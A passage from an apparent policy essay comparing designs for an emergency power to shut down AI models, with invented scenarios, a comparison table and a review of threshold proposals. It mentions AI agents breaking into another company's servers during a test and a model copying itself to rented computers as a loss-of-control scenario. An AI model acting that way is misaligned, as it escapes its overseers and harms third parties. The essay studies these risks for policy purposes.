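Unlike Title II, this clause lets judges review every finding, although they would probably defer to the Secretary on likelihood. The order would stay in force while they decided, so a company might win its case only after the order had expired.

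### Four scenarios

The table compares three versions of the trigger. The standard-only version is the model clause without its presumptions. The number-only version requires a shutdown when a model's time horizon passes 40 hours under METR's standard scoring, or when a single event kills 10 people or does $100 million of damage. The mixture is the whole clause. The facts are invented:

- **Capability jump.** A developer finishes a model that seems far better at hacking than any before it. Two evaluators both put its time horizon at 30 hours with standard scoring and 200 hours with another reasonable method. It has harmed nobody.
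- **Intrusion during a test.** AI agents in an evaluation break into another company's servers. The developer stops the test the same day.
- **Widespread small harms.** A chatbot contributes to serious mental illness in 2,000 people over a year, at a steady rate.
- **Pretext.** A Secretary wants to punish a company that has criticized the government. Its model is about as capable as its rivals' and has been in no incident.

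| Scenario | Standard only | Number only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability jump** | Officials may act, but nothing makes them look | No order, because the official score is 30 hours | The split scores force a review within 14 days |
| **Intrusion during a test** | Officials may act if the danger continues | No order without deaths or large losses | Presumed risk and a decision within 72 hours; probably no order if the developer has stopped the agents |
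| **Widespread small harms** | Probably no order, because the harm is not urgent | No order, because no single event is large enough | No presumption without a sudden rise, and probably no order |
| **Pretext** | The board, the written reasons and the court make an order difficult | No order, unless the model passes a number | The same safeguards as the standard alone |

The number works worst in the first two scenarios. It isn't triggered by a possible danger because of a choice about scoring, or by a real intrusion because the damage was small. The mixture improves on the standard mainly by requiring the Secretary to conduct a review and explain her decision. This may not be enough, because if the developer releases its new model on the third day of the review, the Secretary will have to make all six findings without a presumption. The clause also has an unfair advantage in the intrusion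 scenario because it was drafted after the Hugging Face intrusion, when leaving out an exclusion for testing was an obvious choice.

None of the three versions helps the chatbot's users much, which is probably right for an emergency law. If the number-only version counted every case over a year, it would keep the chatbot shut down permanently. A consumer protection agency could instead require changes to the product after a normal hearing.

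A number gives the best protection against a pretext, because an official cannot invent a time horizon of 40 hours as easily as a "substantial risk". But once every leading model has passed the number, it no longer protects companies, and they depend on the government to enforce the law evenly. A dishonest Secretary could even use the presumptions against a company she dislikes, by relying on its minor intrusion last week while ignoring a rival's. The requirement to publish reasons for declining to act would at least expose the different treatment. In this scenario, the main protection comes from the board, the requirement to give reasons and the court, all of which the standard-only version also has.

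### Broad discretion

Some legislators would give ministers more freedom than this. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative member of the British Parliament, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with support from 11 other MPs. TechRound says the amendment would let ministers order a shutdown of AI systems or data centers once an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, national security or services the country depends on.

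The argument for wording of this kind is that AI will surprise whoever writes the list. The exclusion for structured testing in the Kill Switch Act is a recent example. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an older one. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. If they missed that with a century of experience of influenza, the drafters of an AI statute will miss more.

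The difficulty of predicting the danger is a good reason to describe it broadly, as the model clause does with "threatens human life". It is a much weaker reason to leave out the comparison with ordinary powers or the expiration date, because neither depends on that prediction. The power to switch off data centers is also far less targeted than a power over one model, since a single center may serve thousands of businesses unrelated to the emergency.

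### Abuse and permanent emergency

Winter and Bullock take nearly the opposite view. They accept that the worst AI scenarios would need fast executive action, but they deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals, citing the risk that governments would use them against political enemies or to entrench themselves. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they thought officials seemed to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They also acknowledge that a government might need to cut a company out of the supply chain quickly in a real emergency.

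They would spend heavily on preparation instead. Developers would report test results to the government, employees could safely disclose dangers, and a reserve of outside experts would be ready to advise. They argue that a better-informed government would be less heavy-handed, which is plausible. Most of these measures would also improve an emergency power, because the Secretary's board needs good information to make good decisions.

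Without a dedicated emergency power, officials in a hurry will use whatever law is available. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which have no board, no fixed expiration date and little court review. A narrow AI law might be safer, but only if officials cannot keep using the looser law instead. A drafter worried about abuse would therefore specify that the new power is the only one available for emergency orders against domestic AI systems. Congress might refuse, since this would limit the president's options in an unforeseen crisis.

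The fear of permanent emergency is harder to answer. In 2008 the Fed relied for months on circumstances that had "continued since" March, and a Secretary could similarly renew an order every two weeks on almost identical findings until she reached the 90-day limit. By then many of the company's customers may have moved to a competitor, so even a temporary order could permanently damage a firm that posed no danger.

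### Thresholds agreed in advance

A third group would rather settle the thresholds and the responses before any emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already proposed preparing the government for fast-moving AI threats, borrowing from planning for terrorism and pandemics. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommend that developers commit to taking specific safety measures if a model reaches a specific dangerous capability. They compare these commitments to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Chinese emergency law divides a response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and they would use the commitments in the first two phases.

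A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" that call for more oversight and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. The red line for biology is defined in words, as a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents. Benchmark scores serve as evidence that a model has crossed it.

Agreeing in advance helps because nobody yet knows which company the rule will hurt, and it gives developers time to prepare. But the published proposals leave much of the hard work undone. Khan notes that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would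 let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. A failed test would then be the trigger, so the tests would have to be much more reliable than METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mengesha and colleagues like the principle but warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action altogether. Developers publish different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest working out the response first. A government can establish who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers tonight, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency act, without agreeing on how likely the event is.

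They tested this approach on scenarios involving loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks and concentrations of power. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the largest share of scenarios. But restricting a model's deployment was decisive most often, in 32 percent of scenarios, compared with only 4 percent for mobilizing institutions. The results are very preliminary because the team had rated only 13 of 65 possible responses, most of them with one or two assessors. If the results hold up, most of a government's preparation should go into coordination that needs no emergency finding, and a shutdown power would be decisive in perhaps a third of cases.
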